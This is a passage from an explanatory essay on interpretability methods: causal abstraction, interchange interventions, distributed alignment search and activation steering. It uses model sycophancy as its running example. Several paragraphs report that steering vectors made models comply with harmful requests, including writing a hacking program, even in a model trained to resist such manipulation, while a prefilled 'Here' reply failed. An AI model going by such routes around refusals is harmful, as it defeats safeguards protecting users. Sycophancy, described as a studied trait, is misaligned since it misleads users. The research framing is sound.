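In a toy network, the activation at one layer is two numbers, (n₁, n₂). The network agrees if n₁ + n₂ is above 1.5 and praises if n₁ − n₂ is above 1.5.

| What the user does | Activation | Reply |
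|---|---|---|
| Insists and fishes for praise | (2, 0) | Agrees and praises |
| Only insists | (1, 1) | Agrees |
| Only fishes for praise | (1, −1) | Praises |
| Neither | (0, 0) | Neither |

### Intervening and translating

The central condition of causal abstraction is an equation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard write as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the small model and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the small model's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition in words: intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then making the translated intervention.

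*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't settle where in the network each variable of the small model is. Constructive abstraction also requires a separate group of network variables for each variable of the small model, and a rule for computing that variable's value from its group. Some network variables may belong to no group.

In the toy network, neither n₁ nor n₂ alone corresponds to A or P, but their sum and difference do. An alignment map re-expresses the activation so that each part plays the role of one variable. Here it is

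(n₁, n₂) → (n₁ + n₂, n₁ − n₂),

where the first new coordinate plays the role of A and the second that of P. To test H2, take the neutral run as the base and the flattering, agreeing run as the source. Their new coordinates are (0, 0) and (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (2, 0), which is (1, 1) in the original numbers. The network then agrees without praising, as H2 predicts.

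Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the small model's. The table gives the predictions for three swaps from the flattering, agreeing run into the neutral one:

| Part swapped | H1, if this part is S | H2 | Toy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | Agrees and praises | Agrees and praises | Agrees and praises |
| n₁ + n₂, keeping n₁ − n₂ | Agrees and praises | Agrees | Agrees |
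| n₁ − n₂, keeping n₁ + n₂ | Agrees and praises | Praises | Praises |

Swapping in the opposite direction removes the same behaviours from the flattering run.

### When H1 passes and when it fails

Suppose a researcher tests only prompts where the user does both things or neither. Then n₂ is always 0, and n₁ is 2 in the sycophantic runs and 0 in the others. If H1 locates S in n₁, it predicts the result of every swap, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, the same as H2's. The last two rows of the table don't refute H1, since they show only that S isn't located in those coordinates. On these prompts, H1 is a correct but coarser description of the same network.

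With all four kinds of prompt, there are 16 pairs of base and source. Copying n₁ from the flattering, agreeing run into the run where the user only insists gives (2, 1), and the network agrees without praising. H1 predicted both. If S counts as 1 only when n₁ is 2, H1 is right for 10 of the 16 pairs, or 62.5 per cent. Moving S elsewhere can't bring this to 100 per cent, because the network sometimes agrees without praising and H1 has no state in which that happens. H2 is right for all 16 pairs, whichever of its variables one swaps. (A researcher who scored only agreement would miss the failure, because S could then simply track agreement.)

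This version of H1 is easy to refute because it wrongly predicts even the model's ordinary replies. A more plausible version treats sycophancy as a general disposition that shows only when the user applies pressure. In this version, S is 1 if the user insists or fishes for praise. When S is 1, the model agrees if the user insists and gives praise if the user fishes for it.

The revised H1 and H2 predict the same ordinary replies, so only interventions can distinguish them. In one test, the base is the run where the user does both, and the source is the run where the user only fishes for praise. S is 1 in both runs, so the revised H1 predicts that swapping S changes nothing. H2 predicts that swapping A stops the model from agreeing. If the source is the neutral run instead, the revised H1 predicts that swapping S stops both behaviours. In the toy network, neither swapping along a single direction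 nor swapping both numbers produces the pattern the revised H1 predicts.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, researchers don't know the alignment map in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
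2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations with the same matrix.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, then undo the rotation.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the small model's prediction.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with other pairs.

The network's own weights never change. In the toy network, DAS would have to find a rotation of 45 degrees. (A learned swap can also inflate an effect or work through pathways that the network normally leaves dormant.)

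Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on the network mentioned earlier that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The small model had one variable for whether the first two objects match and another for the second two. In the first layer of a 16-neuron version, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the better of two methods limited to groups of individual neurons reached 0.73. But its accuracy fell to 0.57 in the second layer and to chance, 0.50, in the third. One likely reason is that the later layers had already combined the two comparisons into an answer.

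Two variables can therefore be present at one layer and impossible to find at another. The same is true of sycophancy, where Vennemeyer's two agreement directions almost coincided in early layers and separated in later ones.

The result also depends on how finely the small model divides things up. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an accuracy of 1.00. But when the researchers searched inside the subspace for that variable, they found separate parts for the identities of the two words, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98, so the apparent representation of one relation was a pair of representations of words. The variable for matching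 objects did not split in this way (accuracy 0.51).

A similar search inside S could reveal separate parts for agreement and praise. Without that search, giving S four values (neither behaviour, agreement only, praise only, and both) easily makes H1 pass. If S is the whole activation, this model passes all 16 swaps in the toy network, and it formally has only one variable. At the other extreme, any network is an abstraction of itself, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes is "not very useful". A claim that sycophancy is one variable is therefore incomplete without the inputs, the layer and the grain.

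### Why a steering score is weaker evidence

The toy network's difference-in-means vector, computed on prompts where the two behaviours occur together, is (2, 0). Adding it to the activations for all four kinds of prompt gives (4, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0). The network agrees and praises in every case, so steering succeeds on 100 per cent of prompts, including the two kinds on which H1 fails. H1 and H2 both predict this result, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence for either.

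Steering tests only a push in one direction, and a push that always produces agreement can't be checked against cases where nothing should happen. Interchange interventions test a whole pattern of effects, including such cases. In 8 of the 16 pairs, for example, A has the same value in base and source, so H2 predicts that swapping it leaves the reply unchanged.

Steering can also put the network in states it never normally reaches. In ordinary runs of the toy network, n₁ is at most 2, but steering raises it as high as 4. Swapping keeps each value within its normal range, though it can produce new combinations, such as (2, 1).

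A steering direction may not carry information about the input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parasite Features* that a model can have a direction that changes whether it writes "is" or "are" without distinguishing singular subjects from plural ones. Such a direction doesn't represent the subject's number, even though it controls the output.

### Any network can implement any algorithm

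How much a swap reveals depends on how tightly the alignment map is restricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any algorithm that gives the same ordinary outputs if the map is unrestricted.

The toy network shows how this works. Suppose the alignment map puts S in one new coordinate and a number identifying the type of prompt in the other. Swapping S can then create combinations that never occur in ordinary runs, and the map is free to assign them any unused activations:

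| What the user does | Ordinary activation and reply | Activation and reply with the other value of S |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 0), agrees and praises | (0.1, 0), neither |
| Only insists | (1, 1), agrees | (0.2, 0), neither |
| Only fishes for praise | (1, −1), praises | (0.3, 0), neither |
| Neither | (0, 0), neither | (0.4, 0), neither |

The revised H1 now passes all 16 swaps, even though agreement and praise depend on separate coordinates of the network. The researcher has built S into the map, which identifies the network's prompt from its activation, computes S, and looks up an activation that produces the right reply.

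The general proof constructs such a map layer by layer. It assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the map can always identify the input;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
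- the network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they argue that it seems to hold in practice.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't apply to the original H1, which gets some of the ordinary replies wrong. It does apply to the revised H1, H2 and any other models that differ only under intervention. Unified and fragmented models of sycophancy can differ in just this way, so the test can't distinguish them if the maps are unrestricted.

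Such maps can sometimes be learned in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm's accuracy reached 100 per cent even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

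Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every candidate passes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how flexible a probe should be. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear.

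For large language models, the restriction to linear maps may matter little. A linear map can give one variable several dimensions, so it could capture Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, which lies on a curve within six dimensions. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks.

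But linear maps can also produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues consider adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman and has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along a direction between the two can turn a difference in gender into a change along the verb direction. The model then seems to choose "is" or "are" by gender, though it never does. They call this a parasite feature, and report that DAS with linear maps finds such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. A false sycophancy variable could arise in the same way, from one direction that records that the user is insisting but has no effect, and another that produces praise.

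### The reply from generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem. In their view, a network with a suitable map does implement the algorithm, in the minimal sense that the map shows how to control the network. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and want to predict its behaviour on new inputs and after further training. An algorithm explains more if it helps with those predictions.

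They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child has learned a general algorithm, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness does so, at best, only within a limited domain. Similarly, a researcher who finds S with false sums should check whether the same swap predicts replies to users who want approval for a bad poem. The lookup table above makes no prediction about these users because it has no entry for them.

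The experiments partly support this reply. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They agree that generalisation should play a crucial role. But their maps did generalise to new examples that resembled the training data, so a held-out test is informative only if it differs enough from the data used to find the map. Even then, such a test may not detect parasite features. If the direction that registers gender and the direction that controls the verb both work in new sentences, their false combination probably will too.

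Generalisation can also be a reason to prefer a simpler model that fits less well. Suppose H2 predicts 95 per cent of swaps, and a more complicated model predicts them all by including every exception. Under H2, some of those exceptions may be mistakes, such as the network treating a request for praise as insistence on the sum. The complicated model counts the same cases as correct, so it can't explain the wrong replies as errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simpler algorithms may also be better at predicting new behaviour. The choice between H1 and H2 is therefore partly a judgement about which explains more, and the theory gives no exact rule for making it.

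### Which actions count as interventions

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) raise a separate problem in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* A causal model predicts the effects of interventions on its variables, but experimenters perform actions in the world, so someone has to decide which actions count as which interventions. Suppose an experimenter tries to raise S and only agreement increases. A defender of H1 can reply that the experimenter changed something other than S. If an action counts as an intervention on S only when both behaviours change, no experiment can refute H1.

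Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four rules that each look reasonable:

- An action that has the predicted effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the model doesn't allow counts as no intervention.

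Together, these rules guarantee that any model that fits the ordinary data will pass every experiment. To make a model falsifiable, researchers have to drop at least one rule. For example, they might count only actions that set a variable independently of its usual causes.

One of their examples is close to the sycophancy problem. Suppose a heart-disease score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. A model that includes only total cholesterol, fitted to ordinary data, predicts a rise of 0.5 for each unit. But raising the total by one unit through LDL raises the score by 2, while raising it through HDL lowers the score by 1. "Raise total cholesterol" can therefore mean different interventions with different effects, and so can "raise sycophancy" if the sycophancy score adds agreement and praise.

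Causal abstraction translates interventions into a more detailed model, but this problem remains because one then has to decide which actions count as interventions in that model. Jørgensen and colleagues see a potentially infinite regress here, but they treat neural networks as an exception. A network's computation is itself a causal model, and it is clear what overwriting an activation means. Their criticism therefore has less force against a swap at a specified location than against claims about training. For example, developers might try to make a model more honest with human feedback or with a set of written principles, and no shared convention determines whether these are the same intervention on honesty.

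A milder circularity can affect DAS, because it selects the swap that best produces the predicted outputs. Researchers can limit this by fixing the swap and testing it on new kinds of prompt. They then have to count a wrong prediction against the causal model instead of looking for a better swap.

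## How a successful intervention can mislead

Suppose a researcher trains a direction so that swapping the activation's component along it stops a model from agreeing with false sums. Even if the swap also works on new prompts, the direction may not represent the model's tendency to agree. The swap may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or the training may have exaggerated a small effect. Many other directions may work equally well, and the swap may create activations that no prompt could produce.

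### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the first problem with a network of three neurons. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃,

so the output y always equals x. The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also contains x, but the output ignores it. The second is dormant: it is always 0, but the output would respond strongly if it changed.

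A base input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two neurons, changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output would also be 5 if this direction carried the input, but the third neuron, which actually carries it, is still 1. The difference between the inputs came from the first neuron, which the output ignores, and it affected the output through the second neuron, which is normally dormant. Swapping either of these two neurons alone doesn't change the output. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe combine two directions in the same way.

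Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the store. To complete them, the model uses information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention heads write this information into the residual stream and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after the MLP. They then copied activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how far this closed the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

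| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the learned direction closes nearly half of the gap, while copying all the activations slightly widens it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output also eliminates most of the direction's effect. This MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. The residual-stream direction hardly depends on its corresponding part, which is the part that the heads that copy the name can't read.

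The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that seemed not to store them. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with interventions along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of each direction, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that has no role in recalling the fact.

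### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the ignored part can make a good direction fail too. In the three-neuron network, (0, 0, 1) is the direction that carries the input. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

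That result depends on not rescaling the vector after removing the ignored part. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full 5, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the drop larger. But their objection still holds in another form, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones here. This network's output depends on only one direction, and whatever remains after removing the ignored part must lie along it. The test can do better in GPT-2, where the remaining part could lie anywhere in 768 dimensions.

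Wu and colleagues also point out that rotating the coordinates turns the network's calculation into x − x + x. On this description, the supposedly illusory direction carries one copy of the input, which a second copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but consider it unlikely in real models, because then every MLP between two communicating components would probably contain such a pair of cancelling signals. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

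The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 itself. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Their own search found directions that changed the answer in about 70 per cent of cases in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues reply that three components that each closed half of the gap would together change the answer. Both sides can agree on what matters for a claim about representation, that the model doesn't normally get the name's position from this MLP. A similar direction for sycophancy would show that researchers can make the model agree through that part of the network, but not that the model ordinarily agrees that way.

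### Parts that exceed the whole

A learned direction can also exaggerate an effect that does exist. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why swapping part of an activation often changes the output more than copying all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation. To first order, meaning for changes small enough that the output responds in proportion, the effects are

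whole activation: w·Δ

component along a unit vector d: (w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the activation into perpendicular components, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. So one component can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 4.9), so that copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.77, 0.63). Swapping along it changes the activation by (0.6, 0.49) and the output by 0.6 + 4.9 × 0.49 ≈ 3. Swapping the perpendicular component changes the activation by (0.4, −0.49) and the output by about −2. The first swap has such a large effect because it changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts but strongly influences the output. If w were (0, 1), copying the whole activation would not change the output, but swapping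 along the halfway direction would still change it by 0.5. This is another example of the dormant pathway.

Training tends to find such directions. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired word becomes more probable, even after the swap matches the effect of changing the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this excess in 14 models at the last activation before the logits, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Depending on the model, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of changing the prompt. When they changed only the loss, to penalise any difference from the effect of changing the prompt, the median difference was 3.0 per cent.

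Earlier in the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places the researchers tested in six small models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 0.5B judged whether a film review was positive or negative. Copying the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer 9 per cent as far as changing the review did, while swapping the DAS direction moved it 86 per cent as far. When the researchers prevented the swap from changing the model's attention, the DAS direction's effect also fell to 9 per cent. Across all the places, training DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt still produced an excess, but training it to match the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place removed most of that excess.

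These results affect how to interpret CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating linguistic features on 29 tasks. DAS scores highest, with a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-activation copying, depending on model size. But when measured against a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS was no more selective than whole-activation copying on the median task at seven of the nine sizes. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swaps the base and source word positions, which affects 19 tasks. After they corrected this, probes and difference-in-means vectors scored close to whole-activation copying on those tasks, while DAS still exceeded it on all 19.

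They recommend a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever works better.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this. If it is larger, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If copying the whole activation has no effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

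They also advise repeating the intervention with attention held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on a change in attention.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction represents the right thing. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction passes because it has the same effect as copying the whole activation. A valid direction can also fail the check. If agreement and praise have opposite effects on some output, copying the whole activation may change that output very little, while swapping agreement alone changes it a lot.

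Most of the trait vectors discussed so far are differences in means, which weren't trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that outside the task with the two names, swapping along such vectors had 88% of the total effect of copying whole activations, so this kind of inflation is mainly a problem for trained directions. But they didn't test steering, where the experimenter chooses the strength. Someone who tries many layers and strengths and reports the best result is also selecting for a large effect.

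### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector with a genuine, uninflated effect may not be the only one that has it. For gentle steering,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of every logit to every number in the activation. If the later layers ignore a vector u, then Ju = 0 and

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

Adding u or 10u to the steering vector therefore leaves the output unchanged. In the three-neuron network, (0, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0) both raise the output by 2, though their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector.

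The ignored part matters more in an interchange than in steering, because an interchange moves the activation only as far as the two runs differ along the chosen direction. In the three-neuron network, steering works along both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2, but swapping does nothing along the first and changes the output completely along the second.

In a language model, J varies with the prompt, so a vector is exactly interchangeable in this way only if it has no effect on any prompt. There may be no such vector, so the practical question is whether many vectors come close.

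Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this with formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector and made an altered version by adding a random vector at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the replies to 100 prompts under the original and altered vectors. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores. The average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they counted a difference as negligible.

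Two vectors that do nothing would also pass this test, because the reported effect sizes compare one steered condition with another, not with the unsteered model. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores at zero strength and write that steering reliably shifts behaviour, but they give no effect size for the shift. The added vectors also had length 1, so they would hardly change a trait vector that was much longer.

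Another of their experiments makes weak steering a plausible explanation. They compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54 but produced similar scores (d = 0.19). Across all ten comparisons, covering five traits in two models, d was below 0.27. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same method could equally well return the opposite vector. If these vectors strongly affected the traits, and nobody had chosen their signs to match, some of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way.

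The trait vectors changed the logits, but adding a perpendicular vector of the same length then moved the logits further, by 85 to 105 per cent of the original change in Qwen and 54 to 84 per cent in Llama. The later layers clearly responded to these additions. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the trait vector with a random one, but we would expect this anyway, since a replacement removes one vector's effect as well as adding another's.

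Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how much of the activation space the later layers ignore by counting the directions along which activations barely varied across 200 prompts. But a direction that barely varies may be dormant rather than ignored. For example, the second neuron in the three-neuron network never varies, yet the output is more sensitive to it than to either of the others. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the later layers ignore directions with little variation.

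Their conclusion is still probably right, because the three refusal vectors Cheng and colleagues studied all changed refusal despite having low cosine similarity to one another. Those vectors may differ mostly in components that the later layers don't use.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost certainly doesn't match what the model would compute from any text. One can list all possible prompts, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. If prompts could only produce the values 1, 2 and 3, adding 0.4 to any of them would give a value that no prompt produces.

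But a steering vector comes from the same network rather than being random, so it might in principle always lead from one of these points to another. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the distance between a steered activation and another prompt's ordinary activation as a function of the network's weights. Under their assumptions this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. They construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so an exact match has probability zero when the initial weights are random. They extend the result to trained models using earlier work on how training affects such functions. Someone could still choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely diverge at the next.

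The theorem ignores rounding and covers only exact matches. A steering vector a billionth as long would also produce activations that no prompt produces, but it would hardly affect the model. Interpretation depends on whether a steered activation is close to one that a prompt produces and that has the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work.

Their experiments provide a little evidence on this. In three models with at most about a billion parameters, they used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead chose the token with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if unsteered. For example, steering made one model write a hacking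 program, but the prompt recovered from its steered activations was nearly the same request, which the model refuses without steering. So a steered activation and the nearest ordinary one can lead to quite different behaviour.

They also gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With enough examples it often complied, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They interpret this as a sign that the examples work by a different mechanism than steering. That interpretation seems too strong, because 64 examples change much in an activation besides refusal. The total distance could grow even if the examples and the steering changed refusal in the same way.

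Developers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to resist manipulation of its activations. Steering still made it comply with harmful requests 91 per cent of the time. Making its reply begin with "Here" never did, although this worked 93 per cent of the time on the ordinary version. This tests only one way of prompting, but it shows that a behaviour that is easy to steer can be hard to produce through text. The steering result alone would have given a poor picture of how the model responds to harmful requests.

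### Steering vectors without the expected features

A vector may change a trait without activating the model's concept of it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether vectors contain the concepts they are meant to activate, using 950 concepts, five layers of Gemma 2 2B and four ways of computing vectors. Shukla decomposed each vector with a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained to steer had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts. The other vectors matched some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

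The autoencoder could be the problem instead. It describes an activation as a sum of features in amounts that can't be negative. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) identifies this as a reason to distrust it on steering vectors. A steering vector is often a difference between two activations, so it may have to subtract a feature. Suppose the vector for honesty is the negative of the feature for deception. Adding it could make the model more honest, but the autoencoder would give the deception feature a value of zero, and the test would count this as a failure.

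The labels may also be wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe when a feature is active from labels that describe what it causes. A feature labeled "honesty" might be active on text about honesty without making the model honest, so a good steering vector need not contain it. Researchers also disagree about how well these features work as steering vectors. In the AXBENCH benchmark, simple baselines did better, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform them.

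One could separate these explanations by first finding features that change the intended behaviour, then combining them in known positive and negative amounts to build test vectors. If the autoencoder recovered those features from the test vectors but not from ordinary steering vectors, Shukla's result would be much stronger evidence that steering works without activating the concept. If it missed them in the test vectors too, the low recovery rate would reflect the autoencoder's limits more than how steering works.

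## Whether success rates can be compared across traits

Even when a steering vector has none of these problems, its success rate may not be comparable with that of a vector for another trait. Suppose a model shows trait A on 50 per cent of prompts without steering and on 80 per cent with it, and trait B on 2 per cent without steering and 15 per cent with it. A gains more percentage points, but B grows by a larger factor. Which trait is more steerable depends on the scale:

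| Scale | A: 50% to 80% | B: 2% to 15% | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 30 | 13 | A |
| Share of the possible gain | 60% | 13% | A |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.6 | 7.5 | B |
| Change in log odds | 1.39 | 2.16 | B |

### Baselines, floors and ceilings

The odds of a behaviour with rate p are p/(1 − p), and the change in log odds is

ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)).

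A's odds rise from 1 to 4, so its log-odds rise by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. B's odds rise from 0.020 to 0.176, a factor of about 8.6, so its log-odds rise by ln 8.6 ≈ 2.16.

A developer can use percentage points to see how many replies will change. Log odds are closer to what happens inside the model, because when it chooses between two answers, the log odds equal the difference between their logits. A vector that adds 1.39 to this difference raises a rate of 50 per cent to 80, but a rate of 2 per cent only to about 7.5. The same change in the logit difference can therefore add very different numbers of points to two traits. The ratio of rates has a different flaw, because it depends on how the trait is worded. If we measure the *absence* of each trait instead, A ranks first, because its absence falls by a factor of 2.5 and that of B by only 1.15.

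Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, use the share of the possible gain. They tested five steering methods on refusal, hallucination and bias in small open models, and defined

effectiveness = (steered score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

averaged over the datasets for a behaviour. They chose this measure to compare methods on the same behaviour, and warn against using it to compare different behaviours. Bias illustrates the problem. Its effectiveness stayed below 20 per cent, which they think probably reflects high baselines. But if the formula fully corrected for baselines, a high baseline couldn't explain a low score. The few errors that remain may simply be the hardest to fix.

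A baseline near the floor or ceiling can also prevent researchers from testing steering in one direction. Siu and colleagues could test how well steering suppresses refusal but not how well it increases refusal, because the unsteered models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests. They found refusal easier to steer than hallucination or bias, but they limit this finding to suppression.

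### Prompts of unequal difficulty

Log odds don't solve the problem if researchers compute them from an average over prompts. Suppose a model shows trait A 50 per cent of the time on every prompt. It shows trait C 99 per cent of the time on half of the prompts and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, so C also averages 50 per cent. An intervention that adds 1.39 to the log odds of both traits on every prompt raises A to 80 per cent but C to only 51.8 per cent, because 99 per cent becomes 99.7 and 1 per cent becomes 3.9. The log odds of C's average rate rise by only 0.07, even though they rose by 1.39 on each prompt. Computing the change for each prompt before averaging would avoid this, but it requires the model's probabilities or many samples per prompt.

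*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) rates behaviour from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete effect) and finds that scores cluster at the two ends. An average of 3 might therefore mean that the intervention worked completely on half of the prompts and not at all on the other half.

Success rates also depend on how narrowly researchers define a trait. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that steering gets worse as the target becomes more specific. If one study steers "warmth" and another steers "agreement with false sums", some of the difference between their success rates may come from how specific the targets are.

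### Judges and coherence

Different judges can give the same replies very different scores. Robertson and colleagues had three judge models rate 88,000 replies for how strongly they expressed a concept. The averages were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1 out of 100, so a 19-point gap between two traits in different studies could come entirely from the judges. Comparing traits is safer when the same judge scores them all, because the three judges ranked 20 concepts by steerability in similar orders, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.93. But a rank correlation of 0.68 typically means that two judges disagree about the order of roughly one pair of concepts in four.

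The ranking also depends on how much a study penalises incoherent replies. Suppose trait A scores 95 for expression and 45 for coherence, while trait B scores 60 and 75. A wins on expression alone. It also wins on the average of the two scores, by 70 to 67.5. But if one multiplies the scores and divides by 100, B wins by 45 to 43. Robertson and colleagues use the average as their main measure and the product when comparing judges. (With the average, a perfectly coherent reply that shows no trace of the concept still scores 50.)

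Some studies set a coherence threshold instead. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts steering as successful only if the reply is also coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) selects settings that keep at least 90 per cent of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved model. The steered replies in Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours would fall far short of that level.

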